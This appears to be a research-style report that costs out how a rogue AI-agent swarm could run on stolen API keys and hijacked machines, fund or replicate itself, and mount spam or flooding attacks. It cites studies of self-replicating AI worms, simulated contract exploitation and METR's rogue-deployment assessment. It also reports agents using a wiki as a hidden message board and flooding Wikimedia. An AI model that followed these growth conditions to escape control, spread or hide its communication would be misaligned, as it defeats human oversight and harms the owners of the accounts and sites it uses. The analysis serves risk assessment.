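Before AI access was worth stealing, criminals who took over other people's computers often used them to mine cryptocurrency. Mining usually earns them much less than it costs the victim. Charles Parks earned less than 30 cents for each dollar of computing he used, though this is a single case and the ratio depends on 2021 cryptocurrency prices.

That is a better return per dollar than Poison Claude's 5 to 15 percent, yet KPMG says that one stolen key can be worth more to attackers than a rack of hijacked servers. This is because a key can give a thief far more to sell each day. A server with eight H100 chips would cost $526 a day to rent at the October price, so at Parks's ratio it would earn a thief about $150 a day. A key used at the rate of the METR theft would earn $2,860 a day if the thief resold the access at 10 percent of list price, as much as 19 such servers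 would earn.

A swarm running on hijacked machines, including any self-spreading program that carries its own model, also needs machines that can run a model. Willison (2026) ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) on a laptop in November 2026. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 13.5 gigabytes of memory, plus space for the agent's working history. Many office computers don't have that much to spare, and those that do may run the model slowly. Larger models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro need data-centre chips.

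Nobody has a good figure for the share of hijacked machines that could run a useful model, so anyone estimating it has to assume one. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analysed data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected machines. If, for example, 5 percent of those machines could run a useful model and each of these provided compute worth $0.20 an hour, the 294 machines would provide about $1,400 of compute a day, or $42,000 a month.

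The same data contained 24 API keys that still worked. If each allowed $1,000 of use a day, the keys would yield $24,000 a day, 17 times as much as the machines. If each were capped at $250 a month, they would yield only $6,000 a month, a seventh as much as the machines. The better target therefore depends mainly on how many customers have set caps.

The displacement share is low for home computers, which are often idle, and close to 1 for rented cloud servers. A swarm would also lose machines whenever their owners switched them off or removed the intruder, so it would have to replace them continually.

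### Observed yields, and the cases nobody reports

The table includes two more thefts of Gemini access, reported in the forum posts *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* and *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours*. Neither theft lasted a full day, so the daily figures extend each one's average hourly rate to 24 hours.

| Route and case | Dollars per day | Duration | Total at list price |
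|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited: 1,000 agents, fully diverted (illustration) | $100,000 | Until the run stops | $500,000 in 5 days |
| Inherited: one Codex agent using its user's keys | $453 | 1 day | $453 |
| Stolen key: METR | $28,600 | 3 weeks | $600,000 |
| Stolen key: team in Mexico | $41,200 | 2 days | $82,314 |
| Stolen key: startup in South Korea | $85,000 | 19 hours | $67,000 |
| Exposed key: web project | €100,000 | 13 hours | €54,000 |
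| Stolen keys for resale: Unit 42's largest case | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly $1 million |
| Stolen keys for resale: Storm-2139 | Unknown | At least 5 months | Unknown |
| Free credits: Poison Claude's method | $100 per new account | Until the credit runs out | Unknown |
| Mining on cloud machines: Parks | At least $9,600 | Within 2021 | Over $3.5 million |
| Hijacked machines: 5,871 infected (illustration) | $1,400 | Until owners notice | $42,000 in a month |

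The thefts with known durations suggest that one key without an effective cap is worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. But people chose to publicise these cases, usually because the loss was shocking or they wanted a refund. Someone who loses $50 may never notice, and a company whose provider quietly cancels the charge has no reason to write about it.

Even the published losses vary widely. *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* describes a loss of about €400 and mentions others of $2,200, $4,368 and around $6,000. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a family tyre shop in Brazil reports a loss of $14,000. Together with the thefts already described, these make eleven cases, counting the bill of nearly $1 million once. Treating euros as dollars, the median loss is $25,000, but the mean is about $170,000 because the two largest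 cases account for 86 percent of the total.

Resale prices suggest that the typical theft is even smaller. If buyers pay 5 to 15 percent of list price, they expect a stolen account that sells for $30 to provide only $200 to $600 of use, far less than $82,000. This estimate applies to the cheapest accounts.

The published cases are also biased in the other direction, because the largest thefts may be ones that no one has found. The small firms in the table noticed within a day or two because their bills were hundreds of times larger than normal, whereas METR, a heavy user, took three weeks. A company that spends millions of dollars a month could lose $30,000 a day for longer without noticing. The published maximum of about $1 million is therefore not an upper limit. A reasonable guess is that an ordinary stolen account is worth a few hundred dollars and an unusually good one $1 million, with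 some chance of more.

### What limits a theft

A theft ends when someone revokes the key or when the account reaches a cap that really stops the service. Its size is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

- hourly rate × hours until the key is revoked
- cap + hourly rate × delay in the billing system

In March 2026, a month after the theft from the Mexican team, Google introduced spending caps that customers can set for each project. Stephen and Babar (2026) say in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and that customers pay for anything spent over the cap in that time. The thief was spending about $1,700 an hour, so a $250 cap would have limited the team's loss to around $540, including $290 spent during the delay.

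Google also limits how much each account can spend a month, but the limit rises automatically as the account gets older and its owner spends more. Google's *Billing* lists tiers with limits of $250, $2,000, and $20,000 to $100,000 or more. A customer reaches the top tier after 30 days and $1,000 in total payments. At $180 a month, the Mexican team would have reached it within six months, and the automatic limit would then have allowed a theft of at least $20,000. Customers who pay by invoice, often large companies, have no spending limit. Prepaid credit sets a stricter limit because the keys stop working when the balance reaches zero, unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups.

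Some spending limits don't prevent overspending. The loss of about €400 brought the owner's monthly total to €1,006, despite a €600 limit. OpenAI billed dev112 $812 despite a $600 limit, and dev112 advises treating such limits "as alarms rather than brakes".

The owners of the web project that lost €54,000 had also set a budget alert at €80, but it arrived hours late. By the time they reacted, the bill showed €28,000, and the rest appeared later because of delays in reporting costs. AI companies sometimes notice a problem before the customer does. In *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported*, the first warning came from Google's automated systems. Okta says some providers log affected users out and remove their payment cards.

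Revoking a key blocks it immediately but doesn't affect other keys. According to Unit 42, a thief who controls an administrator's account can create new ones and remove the spending limits. Providers can do more by disabling a whole class of keys. Truffle Security's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* found 2,863 working Google keys on public web pages that also gave access to Gemini. At $1,000 a day each, they would have been worth $2.9 million a day to a thief who could use them all. Google has since made Gemini reject keys without restrictions, and Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* says Google planned to reject all keys of the older type by September 2026.

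Spending caps matter even more to a swarm than to a thief who wants a quick profit, because the swarm has to keep its agents running. A thousand agents at standard speed need $100,000 of compute a day. If every key had a $250 monthly cap, the swarm would need 400 new keys each day. At the rate Okta found working keys, that would take data from about 98,000 newly infected machines a day. Without caps, four keys would be enough if each were used at the rate of the METR theft.

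## Whether a swarm could pay for its own compute and grow

A swarm can use inherited or stolen compute only until someone cuts off access. If it earned more than it spent, it could keep buying compute, with no fixed limit on its budget. In tests so far, a few agents have come close to covering their costs, but most have fallen far short.

### The growth condition

For each agent, let r be its hourly income, c the cost of running it for an hour, and ℓ its average hourly loss to shutdowns and seizures. The swarm can grow if:

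r − ℓ > c

Based on what Peter Steinberger's coding agents cost, c is about $4 at standard speed or $18 in Fast Mode. These figures cover only the model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) also counts the cost of outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, so a real agent would have to earn somewhat more.

The loss term ℓ depends on how much an agent keeps in reserve, since it has to pay for compute before its income arrives. Suppose each agent holds a week of prepaid compute, worth $672 at $4 an hour or $3,024 at $18, and loses all of it when someone shuts it down. If agents last 30 days on average, ℓ is the reserve divided by 720 hours, or $0.93 and $4.20 an hour respectively. An agent has to earn $4.93 or $22.20 an hour to break even. If agents last only a week, ℓ equals the hourly cost of compute, and the break-even income is $8 or $36 an hour.

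Whatever remains, r − ℓ − c, is the surplus. If the swarm spends all of it on new agents, each of which needs its own reserve, then:

doubling time = 0.69 × reserve ÷ surplus

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which enters because the new agents also earn.

| Surplus per agent-hour | Doubling time at $4 an hour | Doubling time at $18 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 194 days | 873 days |
| $1 | 19 days | 87 days |
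| $4 | 5 days | 22 days |
| $10 | 2 days | 9 days |

Small differences in income matter most near break-even. If each agent costs $4 and earns $4.10 after losses, the swarm takes over six months to double. If each earns $5, the swarm doubles in less than three weeks, and if each earns $3.90, it shrinks.

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent can survive without a sponsor only if its income covers its costs and it copies itself faster than others shut the copies down. For a swarm that pays for copies out of its income, these combine into one growth condition, which is that agents must last longer on average than they take to save for a copy. An agent that earns $6 an hour and costs $4 an hour to run needs 336 hours, or 14 days, to save $672 for a copy.

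The formula treats shutdowns as independent, but if the agents share a wallet, one seizure could take every reserve. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to be among the first arrangements, because they let a developer collect the profits. The formula also assumes that the thousandth agent earns as much as the first, which is unlikely if they all compete for the same work.

### What agents have earned by theft, in simulation

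The best data comparing income with cost come from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency on a blockchain. Researchers can measure what a flaw is worth by exploiting it on a private copy of the blockchain, where nobody loses money. A December 2025 Anthropic study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which left a profit of $218.

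That is a return of 6 percent on cost. A swarm that earned this continuously, with a week's reserve and no lost agents, would double in about 77 days. It would shrink if its agents lasted less than about 112 days on average.

There are several reasons to doubt that a swarm could earn even this much:

- The profit depended on both flaws. One was worth about $2,500, and if GPT-5 had missed either of them, it would have lost money.
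- Other people got to the same flaws. An anonymous hacker rescued the money at risk from the first while the researchers were arranging to do so, and a thief took about $1,000 through the second four days after the agents found it.
- The contracts had accumulated over six months, so a swarm could not repeat the search straight away. Spread over that time, $3,694 is $616 a month, enough for 154 agent-hours at $4 or 34 at $18. One agent working full time uses 720.
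- Finds are rare. An agent with $672 could check about 550 contracts at $1.22 each. At two flaws per 2,849 contracts, it would have a 68 percent chance of running out of money before its first find. Agents could pool their money to survive bad luck, but that would expose them all to a single seizure.

On the other hand, the first flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, enough to pay for the whole search five times. Xiao and colleagues also expect costs to fall, because the median number of tokens needed for a successful theft fell by about 70 percent over four generations of Claude models. The saving on a whole search may be smaller, since they spent most of the money in their test on contracts where the agent found nothing.

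Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, offer a general formula for the profit from examining one contract. In slightly simplified form, it is:

profit = ρ × p × R − C

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, p is the chance that the agent succeeds in stealing the money before somebody else does, R is the average amount taken, and C is the cost of the attempt. Their system, A1, did best with OpenAI's o3-pro model, at an average of $3.59 per attempt. They add $3 for infrastructure and cap R at $20,000 so that a few huge thefts don't dominate the result.

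If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and the agent starts work at once, p is 46.5 percent. Expected takings are 0.001 × 0.465 × $20,000 = $9.30 per contract, which leaves a profit of $2.71. If the agent starts a week late, p falls to 21 percent and expected takings fall to $4.20, so it loses $2.39 per contract. Gervais and Zhou use the cost of an unusually expensive attempt instead of the average, which reduces the profit further.

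"AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation" concludes that an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000, while a defender, who collects a reward for reporting it, needs the flaw to be worth $60,000. The two flaws in the Anthropic study were worth only $1,847 on average, but together they covered the cost of the search because each attempt with GPT-5 was so cheap.

Much larger sums come from tests on contracts that thieves had already robbed. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulation from 200 such cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. That is about $120,000 for each dollar spent, but no swarm could expect such an income, because all the flaws had already been found, each could pay out only once, and the model may have read about some of them in training. Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test in which ten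 models together took $550.1 million, but they say they cannot determine a profit from it because they chose contracts they knew were vulnerable.

### What agents have earned by working

Agents that try to earn money lawfully have mostly done much worse. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* is a funding request from a developer in Poland. In August 2026, the developer gave an agent $21.50 in cryptocurrency, a server and an instruction to pay for itself. After a month it had earned $1.11, while the server had cost roughly $300. The agent won two contests, one of them against 128 people, but nobody hired it.

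The developer then found that a payment network for agents listed 15,155 services but had only about $32,000 of sales in 30 days, 68 percent of them from a single gift-card service. All of that revenue would keep 11 agents running for 30 days at $4 an hour each, or two at $18. On another marketplace, 290 agents offered their services, but none had ever won a contract.

A blog post written in an agent's voice, *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, gives a similar account. All five of the agent's sources of income failed within about 40 days. Some platforms suspended its account or restricted its use, and it found no work on others.

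Each of these is a single case, and the developer in Poland admits that the agent may not have been good enough. Qu and colleagues cite a better result, an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If it ran all week, it earned about $1.19 an hour. That is far below $4 an hour, but slightly above the roughly $1 an hour that MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs to run. An agent using a cheap enough model might therefore break even, but a thousand such agents could hardly all find readers for 2,000 posts each a week.

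| Test | Income | Cost | Income per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou: o3-pro, per contract, starting at once (modelled) | $9.30 | $6.59 | $1.41 |
| Blog-writing agent, one week | $200 | $168, if it cost $1 an hour | $1.19 |
| Xiao and colleagues: GPT-5 on new contracts (simulated) | $3,694 | $3,476 | $1.06 |
| Gervais and Zhou: o3-pro, per contract, a week late (modelled) | $4.20 | $6.59 | $0.64 |
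| Agent in the 79-day account | $50 | $2,370 | $0.02 |
| Agent told to pay for itself, one month | $1.11 | $300 | $0.004 |

None of the three profitable results accounts for shutdowns or seizures. An agent that holds a week's reserve and lasts 30 days on average needs $1.23 of income per dollar of running cost. Only the result in the top row meets that threshold, and it comes from a model of what a thief might earn.

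### A worm that runs on other people's machines

A swarm that takes over machines instead of renting them doesn't pay for compute, so it might grow without earning anything. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm tested in an isolated laboratory network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, with various versions of Linux and Windows. Its agents used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 chip. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released one agent into the network and left it to spread for seven days.

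On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 70 and 62 percent of the network. (Guan and colleagues give the first share as 73.8 percent, but that appears to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm correctly identified.) Individual attempts often failed, and Clark, in *Import AI 467*, puts the chance of completing every step of an attack at about 37 percent. The worm still spread because other copies kept retrying the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

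A second study from 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, supports the basic finding. In it, open-weight models also broke into simple targets and copied themselves, and the most advanced models succeeded considerably more often.

Guan and colleagues state that "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero". This is true in the sense that the attacker pays nothing extra for each machine. The owners still pay for electricity and clean-up, and their machines run slower, so these losses count towards damage. If the five machines with GPUs had run for the full week, they would have used 840 GPU-hours. At the $1.60 median rent for older chips, that is worth about $1,300, or $66 for each machine the worm copied itself to. The attacker also has to build the worm and supply the first machine, and gives up any money they could have made by reselling the hijacked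 compute.

In the main experiment, every copy of the worm used a shared pool of compute instead of hijacked machines, because the researchers had only 30 chips and wanted to run several test networks at once. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a newly captured GPU machine in 68.8 percent of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting from one chip might spread more slowly.

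The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one deliberate flaw, none had antivirus or monitoring software, and each could connect to all the others. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. In a summary for the public, Guan and colleagues say that even basic segmentation, which divides a network into separate parts, would substantially limit how far the worm could spread.

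A worm like this has its own growth condition. Before its owner removes the worm, each machine that runs the model must lead to more than one other machine that can do the same:

machines taken over × share with a suitable GPU × chance of installing the model > 1

In the test network, 5 of the 33 machines had GPUs, so each GPU machine would have to lead to the capture of about 10 machines. That number would rise to 29 if only 5 percent of machines were suitable, and to 145 if only 1 percent were. The entire worm captured 23 machines in a week, using chips that the researchers supplied. So a worm could spread widely through a company and still run short of compute. It might make up for this with stolen API keys, which the researchers didn't let it use, but then it would again depend on accounts that someone can close.

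### Whether competition would hold a swarm back

Guan and colleagues expect that attackers with hijacked compute would no longer have to save tailored attacks for the most valuable targets. Qu and colleagues accept that agents can't yet make steady profits, but argue that to fund itself, an agent only has to be profitable in one narrow field, or some of the time. They also warn that an agent seeking income may drift into crime if crime pays better.

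The main counterargument is that a rogue swarm would have to compete for income with companies that use the same or stronger models, buy compute in bulk and already have customers. Such a company can add another agent for less than an independent agent pays to keep itself running. Crime may be no easier, since criminal groups and intelligence agencies can also outspend a rogue swarm. The Anthropic study fits this argument, because other people found both flaws without its agents' help.

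Falling model costs would help a swarm's competitors as well as the swarm. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a $4 agent-hour would cost about 31 cents after one year, but the price of the agent's work would probably fall too. Theft is different, because cheaper AI doesn't reduce the money in a victim's account. If all of A1's costs fell 13-fold, its break-even value would drop from $6,000 to about $460, and many contracts that are now too small would become worth attacking. But more thieves would be looking for them, and defenders could search more cheaply too.

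Rising chip rents may make it harder for a swarm to pay for its own compute. Clark describes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that chips will become more expensive as models improve, because each chip will bring in more revenue. Patel estimates that if one H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year (about $29 an hour), 15 times the market price at the time. A swarm with a weaker model would have to pay the same rent out of a lower income. It could avoid the rent by hijacking chips, but owners would have more reason to guard them.

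Whether anyone could stop the swarm from paying for compute is also disputed. Crime is hard to prevent, but to spend the proceeds, a swarm has to deal with companies that can check identities and close accounts, and a larger swarm makes more purchases that someone could notice. Qu and colleagues reply that some services already sell model access and cloud computing for cryptocurrency, that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the currency itself, and that agents can spread across providers and countries. They conclude that central control would make such agents rarer without eliminating them.

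Both sides could be right if larger swarms attract more shutdowns. The agents that earn $6 an hour and cost $4 have to last 14 days. Ten of them might go unnoticed for months and multiply. But if a swarm of 1,000 drew enough attention that its agents lasted only a week on average, it would shrink until they lasted 14 days again. The swarm would then survive at a modest size but not grow indefinitely.

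The most thorough assessment of real agents, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), also distinguishes between starting a "rogue deployment" and sustaining it. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

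The assessment is limited because any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and because METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusion. METR also assessed whether agents could evade control, not whether they could earn enough to pay for their own compute.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The worm experiment and the July attack on Hugging Face came later, but neither swarm had to pay for its compute. The researchers supplied the worm's compute, and the agents in July already had theirs from OpenAI.

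An estimate that covers days or weeks can therefore reasonably set growth from earnings at zero and count only inherited and stolen compute. This assumption is less safe over a year. At a cost of $4 an hour, a steady surplus of $1 would in theory allow 18 doublings, enough to turn one agent into more than 260,000. Long before then, the swarm would probably run out of customers or victims, or someone would shut it down, so a long-term estimate should depend more on those limits than on the doubling time.

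## Spam and flooding: what an attack costs and what harm it does

An AI-agent swarm could write a million forum posts with a few thousand dollars' worth of inherited or stolen compute. Getting the posts published usually costs more than writing them, and the harm they do depends largely on how the site responds. Here, spam means unwanted posts and messages, and flooding means sending a site so many posts or requests that it can't serve its users.

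### The cost of a post that stays up

An attacker pays for every post it submits, but only the posts that filters and moderators leave in place are of any use to it. Each of those costs:

(account price ÷ posts before a ban + text + network access) ÷ share of posts that survive

The following example uses round numbers, all of them assumptions:

- Each post takes 2,000 tokens, including whatever the model reads first. At $2 per million tokens, close to Peter Steinberger's Fast Mode average, the text costs 0.4 cents.
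- An account costs $0.10 and lasts for ten posts, which adds 1 cent per post.
- Network access adds 0.1 cents.
- Half of the posts survive.

A million submitted posts then cost the attacker $15,000: $4,000 for text, $10,000 for accounts and $1,000 for network access. That is 1.5 cents per submitted post and 3 cents per surviving post.

Accounts make up two-thirds of that bill, but their share depends on how quickly moderators ban them. If moderators ban every account after its first post, accounts cost 10 cents per post and text falls to 4 percent of the total. If accounts last for 25 posts, text and accounts cost the same, and if they last longer, text costs more.

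The share of posts that survive can matter more than any of these, because it scales the whole cost. A surviving post costs just over 1.5 cents if 98 percent survive, but $1.50 if only 1 percent do. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, bought 337,768 fake engagements on social media and found that over 98 percent stayed online (2020). That figure is six years old and comes from large platforms, some of which were already improving. On a small forum with attentive moderators, survival could be close to zero, especially if they delete everything a banned account has posted.

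### What accounts really cost

Most platforms verify new users' phone numbers by texting them a code, and vendors openly sell ways to get fake accounts past this check. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the vendors' prices for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US. It was much higher in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93), where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID.

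The table puts some of these prices into the example and leaves the other assumptions unchanged.

| Average price per account | 100,000 accounts | Total for a million posts | Text as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (Meta, Shopify) | $8,000 | $13,000 | 31% |
| $0.10 (X, Instagram) | $10,000 | $15,000 | 27% |
| $0.26 (all platforms, US) | $26,000 | $31,000 | 13% |
| $1.02 (WhatsApp) | $102,000 | $107,000 | 4% |
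| $4.93 (all platforms, Japan) | $493,000 | $498,000 | 0.8% |

The assumed $0.10 per account is therefore realistic for several large platforms, although it may be too low for a big attack. The Cambridge researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, at $0.26 each, each working account costs about $1.24 from the first provider and $0.29 from the second. Heavy demand also seems to raise prices. In the month before national elections, account prices rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp.

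The weakest input is the number of posts an account makes before a ban. The index doesn't measure it, and it varies with each site's moderators. The retail price of fake comments offers a rough check on the whole calculation. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 of them, or roughly 5 cents each. That price includes the seller's profit and is reasonably close to the 3 cents in the example.

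### Why compute is seldom the scarce input

A swarm of 1,000 agents at standard speed uses about $100,000 of compute a day. At 0.4 cents per post, the same sum would pay for 25 million posts. Posting that many every day would take 2.5 million new accounts a day, which would cost $250,000. Vendors keep "millions" of verifications in stock for the UK and the US, so a swarm posting at that rate might run out of accounts within days, while it still had plenty of compute.

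Vendors also want money, which a swarm running on stolen compute may not have. If it sells access to its stolen accounts at 10 percent of list price, it must give up $110,000 of compute to raise the $11,000 it needs for fake accounts and network access. The million posts then use up $114,000 of its compute instead of $15,000, with only $4,000 of that used to write them.

Compute makes up more of the cost when each post takes a lot of work. An agent might read a long discussion, look up the people in it and revise its reply several times. If that took 79,000 tokens, the average length of one request from Steinberger's agents, each post would cost 16 cents to write, compared with 1 cent for its share of a $0.10 account that lasts for ten posts. But if the price of a given capability keeps falling 13-fold a year, writing the same post will cost about 1.2 cents in a year, roughly as much as its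 share of the account.

Making accounts more expensive therefore usually helps defenders more than making models more expensive. The Cambridge researchers argue for regulating SIM cards, since every fake account starts with a phone number. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to outlaw SIM farms, the banks of phone cards that supply the market for fake accounts.

### What moderation costs, and where the harm stops

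If a moderator needs 30 seconds per post and their time costs $30 an hour, each review costs 25 cents. Reviewing a million posts would take 8,333 hours, about four years of full-time work, and cost $250,000. Leverage, the damage per dollar the attacker spends, would be about 17.

A sensible site would review the posts more cheaply. If moderators judged accounts instead, and deleted everything a bad account had posted, they would make 100,000 decisions, costing $25,000. Or the site could have a model read every post first, for about $4,000 at the attacker's token price. If the model passed the 5 percent it couldn't classify confidently to people, their review would add $12,500, and leverage would fall to 1.1. But this works only if the model can tell spam from sincere posts, which is harder when another model has written the spam.

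A site can also stop accepting posts. It might close registration, make itself read-only or shut down for a few days, and it will do so long before it spends $250,000 on review. The harm is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

- posts × review cost per post
- value of the service lost during the closure + clean-up

Suppose a forum is worth $500 a day to its owner and members. A flood of a million posts closes it for three days, and clean-up takes 20 hours at $30 an hour, so the total harm is $1,500 + $600 = $2,100. Reviewing 8,400 posts would cost the same amount, and the attacker pays only $126 for that many. The other 991,600 posts add almost nothing to the harm. For the full million, leverage is 0.14, so the attacker spends about seven times what the forum loses.

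The cap on harm can rise because an attacker can return whenever the site reopens, and the harm then grows with the number of days the site is closed. If the owner gives up, the cap rises to everything the site would have been worth to its members. The cap is also much higher for a large platform, where a single day of service may be worth millions of dollars.

### Small sites under load

Several small sites have recently faced floods, mostly from scrapers, programs that copy text from websites, often to train AI models. The scrapers' operators want the text and have no reason to damage the site, but the flood may still keep readers from reaching it. This kind of flooding needs no written posts and often no accounts, so the first two costs in the formula disappear.

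EN World, a news site and forum for tabletop games, usually has a couple of hundred registered users and a few thousand guests in the early morning. *EN World remains calm amidst a plague of AI bot swarms* (Codega, 2026) reports that the site's owner, Russ Morrissey, found 18 people and 90,000 bots there one morning. Within a few weeks the number of bots was close to 200,000. The site went down on 5 October 2026 and returned the next morning. For part of 8 October, it admitted only logged-in readers.

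The financial damage was modest. EN World has its own server, and a closed site sends out very little data, so the bots didn't raise its fees. The site lost some hours of service, and Morrissey lost some time. But Morrissey pointed out that keeping a site closed "defeats the aim of having a site at all", and expected bots to get past logins eventually.

The forum Free Republic also tried the same remedy, shutting out readers without accounts on 19 November 2026 because of scrapers (Robinson, 2026, *Hornets Jamming Us Up*). Robinson, who runs the site, reversed the change within about 12 hours.

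LWN, a news site for Linux developers, stayed online when 1.3 million internet addresses flooded it with requests over a couple of hours. Its editor, Jonathan Corbet, called the flood the most intense yet and credited earlier work on the site's defences with keeping it up. LWN had avoided captchas, the puzzles that test whether a visitor is human, because it didn't want to inflict them on readers. In replies to Corbet, operators of other sites reported up to 3.7 million requests an hour and 5,000 a second. For a site like LWN, most of the cost probably comes from ongoing preparation for floods.

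AI agents have also flooded small sites, though apparently without meaning to damage them. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board, according to Fortune (2026). The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and cleaned it up, but two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in seven days.

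Reviewing that week's edits at 30 seconds each would have taken 108 hours, or more than 15 hours a day for one person. That work would be worth $3,250 at $30 an hour. Anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents needed no paid accounts, and the text would have cost $52 at 0.4 cents per edit. Leverage would then be about 60, although nobody has published how many tokens the agents used. The real damage was probably well below $3,250, because the wiki had so few readers that closing it would have done little harm.

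A closure doesn't limit the cost of finding out what happened. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Wikimedia discovered this itself and had to do the work. Fortune reported in September that researchers had found more affected sites, 12 in all. If each operator must investigate separately, total clean-up costs rise with the number of sites, even when each site receives only a few edits.

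### Whether the old ratios still hold

The classic evidence on spam, including Rao and Reiley's 100-to-1 ratio of social cost to spammer revenue, comes from bulk email. Their revenue figure draws on work by computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' networks.

One such team measured how often spam led to sales in the spring of 2008. It diverted some of the spam sent by Storm, a network of hijacked computers, so that the links led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Over 26 days, the network sent 347.6 million of these emails advertising an online pharmacy. About 83 million reached a mail server, 10,522 led to a visit, and 28 led to an attempted purchase, or one per 12.4 million emails sent.

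The purchases would have brought in $2,732. Sending that many emails through a commercial spam service would have cost over $25,000, so the campaign would have been profitable only for someone who already controlled the network. The team estimated that it had seen about 1.5 percent of Storm's activity, which implies revenue of around $7,000 a day for the whole network.

Model-written email would have been unprofitable at that rate of sales. Storm's emails earned about $7.90 per million. If a model wrote a separate 300-token message for each recipient at $2 per million tokens, the text would cost $600 per million emails. To cover that cost, the emails would have to produce sales 76 times as often, or about once per 163,000 emails. If prices fell 13-fold in each of the next two years, the text would cost $3.55 per million emails, less than Storm's emails earned. Until prices fall that far,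 individually written messages suit attacks in which each message is worth more, such as fraud against a chosen victim or a comment on a widely read page.

The ratio of 100 to 1 is therefore a poor guide to model-written spam. The attacker's cost rises nearly 190-fold, from less than 0.008 cents per email to about 1.5 cents per post. Victims' costs per message may also rise steeply, because filters caught most of the old spam before anyone read it. In the worked example, leverage ranges from 1.1 when a model screens the posts to 17 when people read them all. Those figures are per dollar spent, whereas Rao and Reiley's ratio is per dollar of revenue. Rao and Reiley also note that the social cost would have been much higher without companies' investment in anti-spam technology, which suggests that the harm could be much greater if filters stop working.

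Comparisons of defence spending with criminal income vary even more. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 update of the study by Anderson and colleagues, estimates that new computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year and defences cost tens of dollars, which suggests a ratio of about 100 to 1. In slides published by Cambridge Judge Business School (2020), Richard Clayton, one of the researchers, summarises the 2012 results as 10 cents of cybercrime against about $100 of defence, or 1,000 to 1.

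However, the 2019 defence figure also covers protection against payment fraud, which costs tens of dollars per citizen. If losses from payment fraud are counted too, total losses and defence costs are about equal. The researchers' advice to spend less on anticipating crime and more on catching criminals may still be right, but multiplying a swarm's attack budget by 100 or 1,000 is not a sound way to estimate the damage.

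### Trust and newcomers

Some of the harm from spam has no market price. One server on Mastodon, a social network of independently run sites, serves a niche community of about 600 people and asks applicants to write a sentence or two about themselves. For almost six years this requirement kept out all but a handful of spammers. Then the moderators approved an application that mentioned the right interests and values, and a few hours later the new account posted an advertisement for a market-research company.

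Similar accounts had applied to other servers, each with a text tailored to that server's community. The operator of the first server strongly suspects that a language model wrote the texts. Administrators connected the accounts only because all of them used the same name, a mistake that would be easy to avoid.

The direct damage was one post, which took moments to delete. The greater harm is that moderators can no longer tell from a well-written application that the applicant is sincere. They now have to accept more spam or turn away more real people. Stricter identity checks would exclude some of those who most need this kind of community, such as people who can't safely reveal who they are. The operator thinks forums like this may become unworkable in perhaps five or ten years.

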